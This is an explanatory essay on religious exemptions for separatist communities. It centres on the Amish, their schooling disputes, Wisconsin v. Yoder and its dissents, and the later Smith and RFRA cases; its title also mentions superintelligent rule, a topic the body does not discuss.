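# Religious exemptions for separatist communities: Wisconsin v. Yoder, the Amish and refusal of superintelligent rule

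## The Amish and what they ask of the state

A religious exemption excuses people, on religious grounds, from a law that still binds everyone else. Some of the hardest requests come from separatist communities, which limit their members' contact with mainstream institutions to keep their way of life. The best-known in the United States are the Amish, a Christian people who travel by horse and buggy and end their children's schooling at about fourteen. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school beyond eighth grade. American arguments about what a state owes to communities that want to be left alone still usually start with that ruling.

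### Who the Amish are

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, a radical wing of the Protestant Reformation. In January 1525 a few reformers in Zurich defied a new city law by rebaptizing one another, because they found no support in scripture for baptizing infants. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* explains that infant baptism also entered children into state records, so it made them citizens as well as church members. A church that people joined only by adult choice was outside the government's control. Civil and religious authorities executed as many as 2,500 Anabaptists in the movement's first century, according to Elizabethtown College's *Anabaptists*, and the persecution strengthened the survivors' belief that the true church would always be a minority living apart.

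In 1693 Jakob Ammann, a preacher in Alsace, broke with other Anabaptists who he thought had grown too worldly and too lax about shunning expelled members. His followers became the Amish. They began moving to North America in the early eighteenth century, and no Amish congregation remains in Europe.

*Amish Population Profile 2026*, from Elizabethtown College's Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies, estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, almost 60 percent of them in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. The population doubles about every twenty years, mainly because families average five or more children and most of them join the church. The count excludes related groups that drive cars.

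Amish church districts govern themselves, with no national body above them. Each district is a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 households led by a bishop, two or three preachers and a deacon. Members nominate candidates for these offices and choose among them by lot. Each nominee picks up a hymnbook, and the one who finds a slip of paper with a Bible verse inside takes the post, usually for life.

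Each district keeps its own Ordnung, the mostly unwritten rules on dress, technology and dealings with outsiders, which members reaffirm twice a year. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* lists attending high school or college among the things that Old Order Amish, the main traditional branch, forbid, along with owning cars and drawing power from public lines. Many districts accept flashlights and diesel engines, because they judge a device by its expected effect on the community rather than by its newness. They forbid owning cars because families with fast transport would be away from home too often.

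The Ordnung becomes binding at baptism, a lifelong vow that most Amish take between 18 and 22. According to Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline*, the congregation may expel someone who breaks the vow. Members then shun that person, for example by refusing to eat at the same table or accept rides and goods from them. Someone who leaves before baptism faces no such discipline.

Baptism comes after rumspringa, the years from about age 16 when young people socialize away from their parents and are not yet under the church's authority. Some buy cars and go to bars, but Elizabethtown College's *Rumspringa* notes that many stick to volleyball and hymn singing, and that a wild period is virtually unknown in some settlements.

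### Eight grades and no more

Most Amish children attend small private schools in which one or two teachers take all eight grades. *Old Order Amish Education* (Johnson-Weiner, 2015) cites an estimate of 55,000 pupils in 2,000 such schools in 2012. A directory for 1967–68 listed only 217 schools. Most of the teachers are young Amish women who left school after eighth grade. Dartmouth professor William Fischel found that reading, spelling and arithmetic fill almost three-quarters of the day, leaving very little room for science, history or art (Dartmouth, 2012).

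Amish schooling varies a good deal around these averages. The most conservative schools teach little besides English, arithmetic and German, while some teachers in progressive settlements take correspondence courses and pass a high school equivalency test. Some families use public elementary schools instead. Johnson-Weiner cites one in Mount Hope, Ohio, where every pupil is Amish and the children work on tablets.

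The Amish end formal schooling at eighth grade partly because their children learn to run a farm or a household by working beside their parents. Their deeper objection to high school is religious. Joseph Stoll, an Amish writer whom Johnson-Weiner quotes, asked how children could grow up "untainted by the world" if they spent six hours a day among worldly companions and teachers. William Ball, the lawyer who argued *Yoder* for the Amish, said the aim of their education was "not to get ahead in the world, but to get to heaven." In the years just before Amish teenagers decide about baptism, a large high school takes them out of the community every day and rewards individual achievement, whereas the church asks them to put the group's will before their own.

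That last point can also weaken the Amish case. If two or four more years of school would lead many young people to decline baptism, keeping them out of school may be part of why they accept it.

### Fifty years of conflict over schools

The Amish mostly accepted public education when their children attended nearby one-room schools. Conflict began when states merged those schools into larger ones and raised the school-leaving age. One of the earliest cases, though, was about a geography lesson. In 1915 Joseph Miller, an Amish farmer near Middlefield, Ohio, kept his twelve-year-old daughter Mary at home after she reported being taught that the earth was round, which he thought contrary to the Book of Revelation. A local justice fined him $20, but a state appeals court later overturned the conviction.

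Wenger (2020), in *Joseph W. Miller and a Case for Reframing Amish Compulsory Education*, uses the episode to argue that historians have framed these disputes too narrowly as religious. Catholics, Jehovah's Witnesses and Christian Scientists were also resisting state control over their children at the time, and they shared with Miller a claim about parents' authority. The argument is persuasive for 1915 but fits the later disputes less well, because in those the Amish objected to high school itself and said that their church forbade it.

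Those disputes multiplied after Ohio's Bing Act of 1921 required school attendance through age 18. Ohio authorities arrested five Amish fathers the following year for keeping teenagers at home, according to the Geauga Maple Leaf's *Glimpse of Yesteryear*. In 1925 Amish families in Dover, Delaware, founded the first private Amish school. In 1937 Pennsylvania sought to lengthen the school year and raise the leaving age from fourteen to fifteen. More than 3,000 Amish and Mennonites signed a petition against the law, and two years later some families gave up and moved to Maryland. Pennsylvania was still jailing Amish fathers in March 1960, when it held a group of them for five days, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Amish and Mennonites*.

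Tes' *Education, plain and simple* describes a compromise the Pennsylvania Amish offered, under which children past eighth grade would have about three hours of schooling a week. Some Amish communities still run classes on that pattern until pupils turn sixteen.

The confrontation that changed public opinion took place near Hazleton, Iowa, over teachers' certificates rather than high school. In 1961 the superintendent of the neighboring Oelwein district wanted votes for a merger with Hazleton's schools. He offered to lease the two Amish schoolhouses, pay certified teachers and let the Amish keep their own curriculum. Harrington's *Amish school crisis captured the world's attention in 1965* recounts that the Amish voted as a bloc and decided a close election. The Oelwein school board then declared the arrangement temporary and refused to compromise on the curriculum. By 1965 the Amish were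 running both schools with uncertified teachers, in violation of Iowa law.

On Friday, November 19, officials arrived with a bus to take the children to the public school in Hazleton. The pupils were walking in line toward the bus when a woman shouted "run" in German, and they fled through a barbed wire fence into a cornfield while reporters took pictures. The officials caught two of them, a weeping boy of thirteen and a girl of six, and gave them back. That afternoon, when the parents and the press had gone, the officials returned and took the children to Hazleton without resistance. On Monday they tried again, but the pupils screamed and their mothers would not let go of them. The officials left and flew to the state capital to see the governor (Peaceful Societies, 2015).

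Governor Harold Hughes halted further attempts within days (Evans, 2021, *The Amish have some lessons for us*). In 1967 the legislature exempted the Amish from the certification and attendance rules.

### What an exemption is, and what it is not

Iowa's law is a good example of an exemption. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Religious groups exempted from school standards* (2016), a congregation whose principles differ substantially from the state's educational goals may apply to be excused from any or all of the attendance and standards laws for two years. It must supply the name, age and address of every child concerned. For each yearly renewal, officials may require proof that the children have learned reading, writing, arithmetic, some history and the principles of American government.

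The word "Amish" does not appear in the statute. In November 2024 the Iowa State Board of Education's *Religious Groups Exempt from School Standards* recommended renewing exemptions for 85 groups with 1,913 pupils, including several Amish schools at Hazleton and two Hasidic Jewish schools in Postville. But a denomination qualifies only if it had been established in Iowa for ten years before July 1967, so a faith that arrived later cannot apply, even if its objection is sincere.

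An exemption excuses a minority from a law but leaves the law in force for everyone else, so it always raises the question of who else deserves one. People often confuse exemptions with other ways of easing a conflict between a law and a minority, such as repeal. If Iowa had repealed its certification rule, the Amish would have had what they wanted, but so would every other private school, and no child in the state would have kept the protection the rule was meant to give.

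An exemption also differs from self-government over a territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rights that individual members of a minority hold, such as religious exemptions, from the right of self-determination that indigenous peoples and minority nations claim as groups. Levy's *Classifying Cultural Rights* likewise lists exemptions and self-government as different kinds of claim. An Amish district in Iowa has no police, courts or borders. Its families live among non-Amish neighbors under the same county sheriff, and they remain subject to every law from which they have no exemption.

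Officials can also leave the law as it is and not enforce it. Time reported that tolerant Ohio school boards often ignored the Amish boycott of high schools, or let children satisfy the letter of the law by repeating eighth grade over and over. Governor Hughes's moratorium was also a form of non-enforcement. This approach can work for years, but a parent who relies on it is still breaking the law, and it gives them no defense in court if the next superintendent decides to enforce it.

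### How courts decide whether to grant one

A legislature can choose to grant a religious exemption, but the constitutional question is when a court must order one that the legislature has refused. The First Amendment's Free Exercise Clause forbids Congress and the states to prohibit the free exercise of religion. It plainly rules out a ban on Amish worship. A school-leaving age is a harder case, because the law isn't aimed at religion but still requires what the Amish church forbids.

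Much then depends on how strong a reason the court requires. Under rational basis review, the easiest constitutional test, a law need only be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate goal, and laws nearly always pass. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the law must serve an interest of the highest order and be narrowly tailored, which in a religion case means burdening believers no more than that interest requires.

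The U.S. Supreme Court applied the strict test in *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963). Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist in South Carolina, lost her job because she would not work on Saturday, her Sabbath. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, three other employers also wanted her to work Saturdays, and when she turned them down, the state refused her unemployment benefits.

The Court first found that denying Sherbert benefits burdened her religion, because she had to choose between them and her Sabbath. It then asked what the state would lose by paying her. South Carolina answered that people might fake religious objections to collect money. According to the Berkley Center's *Sherbert v. Verner*, the justices thought this danger was remote and that the state could address it in other ways. Sherbert won, and the rule about accepting available work stayed in force for other claimants.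 Under rational basis review she would almost certainly have lost, because preventing fraud is a legitimate aim and requiring people to take available jobs is a reasonable way to do it.

The vote was 7–2. Teaching American History's *Sherbert v. Verner* reprints part of Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent. Harlan noted that South Carolina denied benefits to anyone who turned down work for personal reasons, however pressing, and objected that the Court was now making the state treat religious reasons better than others. His objection is serious and applies to the Amish as much as to Sherbert.

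The choice of test matters a great deal in a school case. A judge applying rational basis review would ask only whether requiring school until sixteen is a sensible way to educate children. Under strict scrutiny, the judge would have to ask what another year or two of school would do for these particular children, and whether a milder requirement, such as Pennsylvania's three hours a week, would do nearly as well.

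In school cases, the state can also invoke *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), its power to protect children and others who cannot protect themselves. An Ohio court relied on it as early as 1890 in a case about compulsory schooling, which Wenger reads as a way of overriding parents in the name of the child's welfare. The state lacked this argument against Sherbert because she bore the consequences of her own Sabbath observance, whereas an Amish father who keeps his daughter home from high school is exercising his religion partly through decisions about her life.

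### Whose interests are at stake

Adult members have the most straightforward claim. They took a vow as adults, they believe salvation may depend on keeping it, and raising children in the church is a large part of what they promised.

Their children have taken no vow. Many will later be glad of their upbringing, and a child gains little when officials drag him off a desk, but a fourteen-year-old's interests are not identical to his parents'. On the bus home that Friday, some of the Hazleton pupils were badly shaken at having disobeyed their parents, while others joked and sang.

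Exemptions can also burden outsiders. In Hazleton in 1965, several veterans resented neighbors who had not fought in recent wars, and some families who had lost sons seemed to blame the Amish for the loss. That same year, self-employed Amish gained an exemption from Social Security, the federal pension system that other workers must pay into. Some outsiders would like an exemption too, for reasons that matter just as much to them but that no church shares.

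## How the Supreme Court decided Wisconsin v. Yoder

### From gym class to criminal charges

The case began in New Glarus, a small town in Green County, Wisconsin, where an Old Order Amish community formed in the mid-1960s. Some of its members had left Iowa to escape the school conflict there, according to Berry's (2005) review of the historian Shawn Francis Peters's book on the case. Jonas Yoder, a hog farmer from Ohio, first objected to gym class because the public school required his daughters to change into gym uniforms and shower afterwards, which he considered immodest.

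In August 1968 the Amish opened their own schools, which stopped at eighth grade. The district stood to lose about $20,000 in state aid. According to Peters, whose account Walsh (2011) reports in *Supreme Court Lecture Recalls Amish School Case*, the superintendent asked the parents to send their children back until the September pupil count was over. The parents saw this as a ruse and refused. Peters says the superintendent then pressed county officials to charge three fathers because their older children, who had finished eighth grade, were not in any school.

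On October 23, 1968, Wisconsin charged Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy under a state law that required parents to keep their children in public or private school until age 16. The Free Speech Center's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* identifies the children as Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14. The Yutzys belonged to a related church, the Conservative Amish Mennonites.

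The fathers hesitated to accept a lawyer because their church opposes settling disputes in court. William Lindholm, a Lutheran pastor from Michigan who had founded a committee to defend the Amish, offered them counsel and money. He reminded them that the Apostle Paul had defended himself in court and appealed to Rome. Church leaders eventually decided that answering a charge was different from starting a lawsuit.

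### The trial and the state courts

William Ball, the committee's lawyer, used the trial to gather evidence for the higher courts. His best-known witness was John Hostetler, a Temple University scholar who had grown up Amish. Hostetler testified that the Amish believe salvation requires a church community separate from the world. He explained that children gradually take on Amish responsibilities and prepare for baptism during adolescence. *U.S. Supreme Court Case*, a summary from Lindholm's National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom, quotes Hostetler's prediction that if the Amish had to absorb the values of an ordinary high school, "their religion will be destroyed."

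Donald Erickson, an education professor at the University of Chicago, testified about what Amish teenagers learned instead. He called their system of learning by doing ideal preparation for adult life in an Amish community. Ball also introduced as evidence a federal study in which Amish youths scored slightly above the norm on basic skills.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Yoder* (1971) summarizes testimony from two local officials that also helped the defense. A former sheriff knew of no Amish teenager in the county who had ever been arrested, and the director of social services knew of no Amish person there who had received public assistance. However, their testimony covered a small community that had been in the county for only a few years.

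Wisconsin conceded that the fathers were sincere and did not contradict the experts' testimony. The county court still convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each. The judge found that the attendance law interfered with their religion but was "reasonable and constitutional." A circuit court upheld the convictions.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed the convictions in 1971. According to the National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom's *High Court Hears Amish School Case*, this was the first time the Amish had won a constitutional right to keep their children out of high school. Courts in Kansas, Ohio and Pennsylvania had ruled against them. Chief Justice Hallows applied the test from *Sherbert* and concluded that an exemption would not defeat the purpose of compulsory schooling. Five other justices agreed with the result but signed a narrower opinion, which allowed the court to reconsider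 the exemption if it ever seriously threatened the school system.

Justice Heffernan dissented alone. He suspected the school authorities of prosecuting the fathers to get state aid, and called that aim reprehensible. But he thought his colleagues had misdescribed the law, which required attendance at some school, not necessarily a public high school. The Amish could comply by opening a vocational school that taught farming, English, mathematics and any religion they chose. He would have suspended the sentences until the Amish had time to set one up, and then dismissed the case.

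Wisconsin's attorney general, who feared that other groups would now challenge other school rules, appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court.

### Burger's reasoning

The Court ruled on May 15, 1972. Two newly appointed justices took no part, and Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the remaining seven. In his opinion, as edited in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, he accepted that states may regulate education and that running public schools is among their most important functions. But he held that only "interests of the highest order and those not otherwise served" could outweigh a legitimate religious claim. The law applied to everyone alike, but that did not save it, because a neutral rule could still burden religion too heavily.

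Burger also gave weight to parents' traditional interest in directing their children's upbringing. The Court had protected that interest in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), when it stopped Oregon from requiring children to attend public schools instead of private ones.

Before weighing the two sides, Burger had to decide whether the Amish claim was religious. He wrote that a way of life, "however virtuous and admirable," could not excuse anyone from reasonable school laws if it rested on secular grounds. The Free Exercise Clause would not have protected Henry David Thoreau when he rejected the values of his time and withdrew to Walden Pond, because his choice was "philosophical and personal, rather than religious." Burger concluded that the Amish claim was religious because an organized group shared their convictions and lived by them every day, and because they traced their separateness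 to Paul's command in Romans to "be not conformed to this world."

Burger justified this line by arguing that a society cannot let every person set his own standards on matters in which everyone has an important stake. That is a good reason to limit exemptions, but it doesn't explain why only religious objectors should get them. A secular parent who thinks high school corrupts teenagers may be just as sincere as Jonas Yoder, and her child would miss the same amount of schooling if she were exempted.

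In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Chief Justice Burger wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Wisconsin's school attendance law required the Amish, under threat of criminal punishment, to do something their religion forbade. He also accepted their argument that high school would pull teenagers away from the community in the years before baptism. If the law were enforced, he thought, the Amish would have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant. He concluded that enforcing it would "gravely endanger if not destroy" the free exercise of their beliefs.

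Burger probably overstated this danger. Berry reports that Peters thinks the Court lost sight of Heffernan's point that the Amish were free to run their own schools for older children. Peters blames Wisconsin's lawyers, who he thinks were outmatched. In Burger's defense, the fathers objected to any high school, public or private, and Burger noted in a footnote that before the trial the state superintendent had rejected a vocational plan like Pennsylvania's because it would not be "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling. Wisconsin had turned down the kind of school the Amish might have accepted. But that is an argument for making Wisconsin accept the Pennsylvania plan, which would have burdened the Amish less than high school and still given their children some lessons.

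Most of the roughly 200 Amish at New Glarus moved away within a few years of winning. Peters gives several causes, including a quarrel over whether the fathers should have fought the case. Jonas Yoder told a reporter that he wished it had been someone else.

### The state's interests

Wisconsin defended requiring school until sixteen mainly on the grounds that education prepares citizens to take part intelligently in politics and adults to support themselves. Burger accepted both reasons but doubted that one or two more years of high school would do much for either purpose for Amish children, who were already getting practical training at home. Raley (2011), in *Yoder Revisited*, counted eight places where Burger stressed how short the disputed period was.

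Under strict scrutiny, Wisconsin had to show that it needed to apply its school attendance law to these particular Amish children. This helped the Amish greatly, because it is hard to show that a girl needs ninth and tenth grade when she already reads, writes and does arithmetic and expects to run a farmhouse.

On citizenship, Burger pointed out that the Amish had prospered for more than 200 years as a law-abiding, self-sufficient community. He likened them to the "sturdy yeoman" whom Thomas Jefferson had imagined as the basis of a democracy. The comparison is generous, because people can obey the law and stay off welfare without being able to judge a public argument, and Wisconsin said it wanted to protect intelligent participation in politics.

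Wisconsin also argued that some Amish children would leave the church and need more education than the Amish had given them. Burger called this "highly speculative" because the state had offered no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, or that those who left became burdens on society. He expected employers to value their reliability and hard work. He may well have been right, but that only answers the worry that people who leave will end up on public assistance. Someone who leaves at twenty and finds steady work as a roofer may still have wanted to be an engineer, which would have required more schooling.

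School-leaving ages were also meant to keep children out of factories. Burger thought this mattered less for the Amish because their teenagers would work on family farms under their parents' supervision.

Finally, the Court considered the state's *parens patriae* power to protect children. Wisconsin relied on *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), which upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness for letting a nine-year-old sell religious magazines on the street. Burger replied that nobody had shown any harm to the physical or mental health of Amish children, or to public safety. He feared that if the power applied here without such proof, it would have no foreseeable limit.

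### What the Amish had to show

Burger's reasoning required the Amish to establish five things:

- They sincerely held the beliefs they described.
- Their religion and their way of life were inseparable, so that a rule about schooling threatened the faith itself.
- Their teenagers were receiving an adequate education by other means.
- Their community was self-sufficient.
- An exemption would not harm the children's health or the public welfare.

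Chief Justice Burger remarked that probably few other religious groups could make the showing the Amish had made. Because of that showing, Wisconsin had to explain in detail how exempting the Amish would damage its interest in education, and it had almost no evidence to offer. A better-prepared state might still have lost, but the Court would have found its opinion harder to write.

All five are largely matters of fact, so the answers can change, and Raley argues that they already have. By the time he wrote, about two-thirds of Amish breadwinners had left farming, and many boys were following their fathers into sawmills and woodworking shops, where the risks are much greater than those Burger had in mind. The share of Americans aged 25 and over who had completed high school rose from 52 percent in 1970 to 84 percent in 2007, so someone who stops at eighth grade now competes with a far better-educated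 workforce. Wisconsin has also raised its school-leaving age to eighteen, so a child who leaves after eighth grade now misses about four years of required schooling instead of one or two.

Raley concludes that the Amish would probably lose under the same test today. His figures on schooling and jobs are strong evidence about the state's interest. The decline of farming is weaker evidence about the burden on religion, because a boy who learns carpentry from his father still learns by doing and avoids a worldly high school.

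Other parts of the ruling are principles that new facts about the Amish would not change. Burger held that the Constitution protects religion but not philosophy, that a neutral law can violate the Free Exercise Clause, and that a state must justify not only its rule but also applying it to these particular believers.

Burger's assessment of Amish education reads as a finding of fact but is partly a choice of values. The experts had testified that education should be judged by how well it prepares a child for life. Burger asked how well Amish training prepared children for life in a "separated agrarian community," which assumed that they would lead that life. Erickson's praise was powerful evidence by that measure, but it has much less force if the aim is to prepare a fourteen-year-old for several lives she might choose at twenty.

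### White's closer case

Justice Byron White saw this problem and still voted for the Amish. Justices William Brennan and Potter Stewart joined his concurrence. The three made up half of the six-justice majority, and Burger's opinion would not have had a majority without them.

*The Accommodation Regime*, a textbook chapter that reprints parts of the separate opinions, quotes White calling the question "close." He wrote that some Amish children might want to become nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers or historians, and would need formal training. He thought the state could legitimately try to give them "an option other than the life they have led in the past."

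White also said the record contained evidence that many children leave the faith when they come of age. Burger had found no specific evidence in the same record that the Amish were losing members. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but White joined Burger's opinion.

White sided with the Amish because little schooling was at stake. The children had attended school for eight years and had learned to read and write. Wisconsin required attendance only until sixteen, and it had not proved that children who stopped two years earlier would be "intellectually stultified" or unable to learn new academic skills later. He said the case would have been very different if the Amish had refused all schooling. By the same reasoning, their case would have been much weaker if Wisconsin had required attendance until eighteen.

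### Douglas and the children's own wishes

Justice William O. Douglas agreed that the Amish had a genuine religious objection to high school, but he complained that Burger had treated the case as a contest between parents and the state when the children had the most to lose. Exempting the parents, he argued, would impose their idea of religious duty on their children. He thought that if a child was mature enough to disagree, the Court should find out the child's view before ruling.

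Douglas cited cases in which the Court had recognized children's constitutional rights, including *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), which protected students as young as thirteen who wore protest armbands to school. An Amish boy might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, he wrote, and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one. He argued that a child whose parents kept him out of high school would be "forever barred" from the modern world's diversity. "Forever" is an overstatement, since some adults return to education, but starting again at twenty is harder than continuing at fourteen.

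Frieda Yoder was the only one of the three children to testify, and she said that high school was against her religion. Douglas therefore agreed with the Court about Jonas Yoder and dissented about Miller and Yutzy, which is why some accounts give the vote as 7–0 and others as 6–1.

Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, so their religious freedom determined whether the state could punish them. Nothing in the record showed that any child wanted to attend high school against a parent's wishes. If one did, the state's siding with the child would raise "grave questions of religious freedom," which the Court left undecided. He added that parents who send teenagers to church schools don't generally consult them either. Stewart, in a concurrence that Brennan joined, agreed that there was no sign that the children disagreed with their parents and said that the case did not concern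 the right of Amish children to attend high school if they wished.

This is correct about who was on trial, but it is a much less convincing answer to Douglas, because nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy what they thought, and their silence is poor evidence that they agreed. Heffernan had already criticized the state courts for not appointing a guardian to represent the children's interests. The fathers had relied on their children's religious freedom as well as their own when they asked the trial court to dismiss the charges, so they were badly placed to object if a judge looked into what the children believed.

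Douglas also thought it irrelevant that the Amish were law-abiding. A religion is a religion, he wrote, whatever its members' criminal records, and he wasn't sure how his own Presbyterians would fare under such a test. He was right that good behavior has no bearing on whether a belief is religious, but it has some bearing on how much an exemption would harm the public, and Burger mainly used it for that purpose. Even so, a court that dwells on a group's virtues may find it easier to excuse people it likes.

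### Would asking the child help?

The one time anyone tried Douglas's remedy in this case, the result was nearly worthless. *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* (Buss, 1999) reproduces the girl's testimony. Frieda spoke in open court in front of her family's minister, who had already testified that her religion required her to stay out of high school. Her father's lawyer asked whether she believed in the Amish religion, whether she wanted to live the Amish way, and whether going to high school would be against her beliefs. She said yes each time, and yes again when the state's lawyer asked whether religion was the only reason she was not in school. Her one surprising answer was that she had not passed every grade. The lawyer got her to say that she had failed only one, and moved on.

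We can't tell from her testimony whether she meant what she said, because a fifteen-year-old who longed to go to high school would have had strong reasons to give the same answers.

Buss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts that children should probably have religious rights of their own, but she objects to officials seeking out disagreement. If Frieda had said she wanted to attend high school, she would have damaged her standing with her family and her church, and the state would have had to get her to school every morning against her parents' will. If the court had heard her out and done nothing, she would have taken that risk for no benefit. If she had lied to protect herself, the court would have made her publicly profess something she did not believe. Buss thinks even asking the question does some harm, because it raises the prospect of a split in the family at a time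 the state has chosen.

In a private interview with a judge, a child would not have to speak in front of the minister and the audience. Courts often ask children for their views in custody disputes, and Buss is more willing to allow questions about religion in those cases because the parents have already separated and asked the court to step in. In a family like the Yoders, the interview would stay private only until the judge acted on what the child said.

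Buss would let a teenager who disagreed with her parents bring her own claim or join their case, with a free lawyer and without needing an adult to sue on her behalf. If she won, the state might have to let her enroll herself in school, or even sign a lease. Buss's model is the procedure that the Supreme Court set out in *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979), under which a pregnant minor can ask a judge to authorize an abortion without her parents' consent.

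This would spare children like Frieda an unwanted interrogation, but Buss admits that it would miss some genuine claims by children who disagree with their parents. It seems likely to miss most of them in a separatist community, where a fourteen-year-old may not know that she has such a right, let alone how to find a lawyer. Buss accepts missing some claims partly because a young person can nurture a religious conviction in private and act on it in adulthood. Schooling is different, because a girl who waits until eighteen has already lost the years in dispute. Buss herself also argues earlier in the article that many believers do not feel free to postpone what they think God commands.

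A state can also protect Amish children without asking them what they want, by requiring some further education of every Amish teenager, as Heffernan proposed. A girl who secretly wanted to attend a regular high school would still be disappointed, but by sixteen she would have studied more English and mathematics without having to oppose her parents in court.

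## From an Amish exception to a general right of religious parents

### The peyote case

In *Yoder* the Supreme Court required Wisconsin to justify applying even a neutral law to the Amish. In 1990 the Court took that protection away from most believers, and for the next thirty-five years it was unclear how much of *Yoder* still applied.

A private drug rehabilitation organization in Oregon fired two counselors, Alfred Smith and Galen Black, for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon then refused them unemployment benefits because they had been fired for misconduct. Adell Sherbert had won benefits in a similar dispute, but she had broken no law by resting on Saturdays. Possessing peyote was a crime in Oregon, with no exception for worship.

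In *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Free Exercise Clause does not excuse anyone from a neutral and generally applicable law, meaning one that doesn't target religion or treat comparable secular conduct better. Oregon banned peyote for everyone, so it didn't have to show an especially strong reason for applying the ban to worshippers.

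Scalia worried about what would happen if courts took strict scrutiny seriously in every religion case. Almost any law conflicts with somebody's beliefs, and he thought many laws would fail the test. His examples included taxes, military service, child neglect laws, compulsory vaccination and traffic laws. Judges could save these laws by applying the test loosely, but that would weaken it in cases about race and free speech, where the Court also uses it. Judges also could not limit exemptions to beliefs central to a faith, because they have no business deciding which beliefs those are. He wrote that a society that ran its laws this way would be "courting anarchy," and that the danger would grow with its religious diversity.

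He preferred to leave exemptions to legislatures, and admitted that small religions would do worse there. Iowa's legislature protected the Amish in 1967, but only after the school raids at Hazleton.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Oregon should win but wanted to keep strict scrutiny. She answered that courts had used the test for years and had struck sensible balances. The country had come nowhere near anarchy in that time, which supported her view. But believers had usually lost those cases, which suggests that judges were already applying the test loosely.

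The opinion stunned many in the legal world, according to the Pew Research Center, which also lists the justices' votes. Four of the justices had also decided *Yoder*. White, who had found that case close, joined Scalia's opinion, and Brennan, Marshall and Blackmun dissented.

### How *Yoder* survived

Wisconsin's attendance law was neutral and applied to everyone, so under Scalia's rule the Amish should have lost. But he left *Yoder* in place, writing that the Court had excused believers from such laws only when they invoked the Free Exercise Clause "in conjunction with other constitutional protections." The Amish fathers had also relied on the right of parents to direct their children's education, which the Court had recognized in *Pierce*. Smith and Black had no such additional right. Lawyers call a claim that combines two rights a hybrid claim.

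Few people found this convincing. O'Connor pointed out that *Yoder* had expressly relied on the Free Exercise Clause. Michael McConnell, a law professor whom Raley quotes, suspected that Scalia had invented hybrid claims only to get around *Yoder*.

Justice David Souter, who joined the Court after *Smith*, explained the logical problem with hybrid claims in 1993. If a claim qualifies whenever it also involves a second right, nearly every religious dispute qualifies, including the peyote case, since a ceremony also involves speech and association. If the second right has to be strong enough to win by itself, the believer doesn't need the Free Exercise Clause.

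Lower courts disagreed about Scalia's passage. Raley reports that the federal appeals courts for the Second and Third Circuits treated it as a nonbinding side remark, and that the Sixth Circuit called the theory "completely illogical." The Tenth Circuit accepted the theory, but only for people who could make a plausible claim under the second right. Scalia seemed to have dropped the idea by 2002, when he objected in a case about door-to-door preaching to turning an invalid religion claim into a valid speech claim.

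### What Congress restored

Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which expressly restores the test from *Sherbert* and *Yoder*. Under the Act, the government may substantially burden a person's religion, even through a general rule, only if it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

Congress meant the Act to bind the states too, but in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997) the Court held that Congress lacked the power to do that. Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith* describes the ruling as a defense of the Court's authority to interpret the First Amendment. The Act still governs federal law, and many states have passed versions of their own. School attendance is a matter of state law, so in a state without its own version an Amish father has to rely on the Constitution.

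Even after *Smith*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025), courts still apply strict scrutiny when a law discriminates against religion, lets officials grant individual exemptions, or treats religious and secular conduct differently. If a state let officials excuse pupils from high school case by case, Amish parents could argue that the attendance law was not generally applicable, and they would not need *Yoder* to get strict scrutiny.

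### Raley's case for overruling *Yoder*

By 2011 *Yoder* looked weak enough for Raley to argue that the Court should overrule it. He applied four factors from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), an abortion case in which the Court explained when it will abandon a precedent. The Court has since overruled *Casey*, but it still weighs similar factors.

**Changed facts.** Besides the decline of farming and the spread of high school education, Raley pointed out that the Amish now run their own schools almost everywhere. They could add a few grades without sending anyone to a worldly high school, and a publisher that supplies Amish and Mennonite schools sells a tenth-grade curriculum. He also noted that in 2004 Congress let Amish teenagers work in sawmills and woodworking shops from age fourteen, against the advice of the Labor Department, which considered the work too dangerous. The law covers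 only teenagers excused from school after eighth grade by a statute or court order, so it depends on exemptions like *Yoder*'s.

**Reliance.** Courts hesitate to overrule a case that people have built their lives around. Raley accepted that the Amish rely on *Yoder*, but he thought they do so largely because teenagers without a high school education find it harder to leave. He noted that more than 90 percent of people raised Amish stay, while 44 percent of American adults have left the denomination they grew up in. He thought the Constitution should not protect a church's interest in limiting its young people's choices.

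**Changes in the law.** Raley argued that *Smith* had made *Yoder* a leftover from an abandoned doctrine.

**Workability.** He cited the disagreement among the appeals courts as proof that judges could not apply the hybrid theory that kept *Yoder* alive.

Raley's points about facts and reliance are in tension. He argues that high school would no longer burden the Amish religion much, because an Amish high school could teach whatever the church wanted. But he also argues that the eighth-grade limit is one of the main reasons the church keeps its young people. If so, ending the limit could threaten the community's survival, which is the burden that persuaded Burger. Raley can reply that keeping people in by leaving them unprepared is not an interest worth protecting, but that argument is about children's rights and doesn't show that the burden has gone away.

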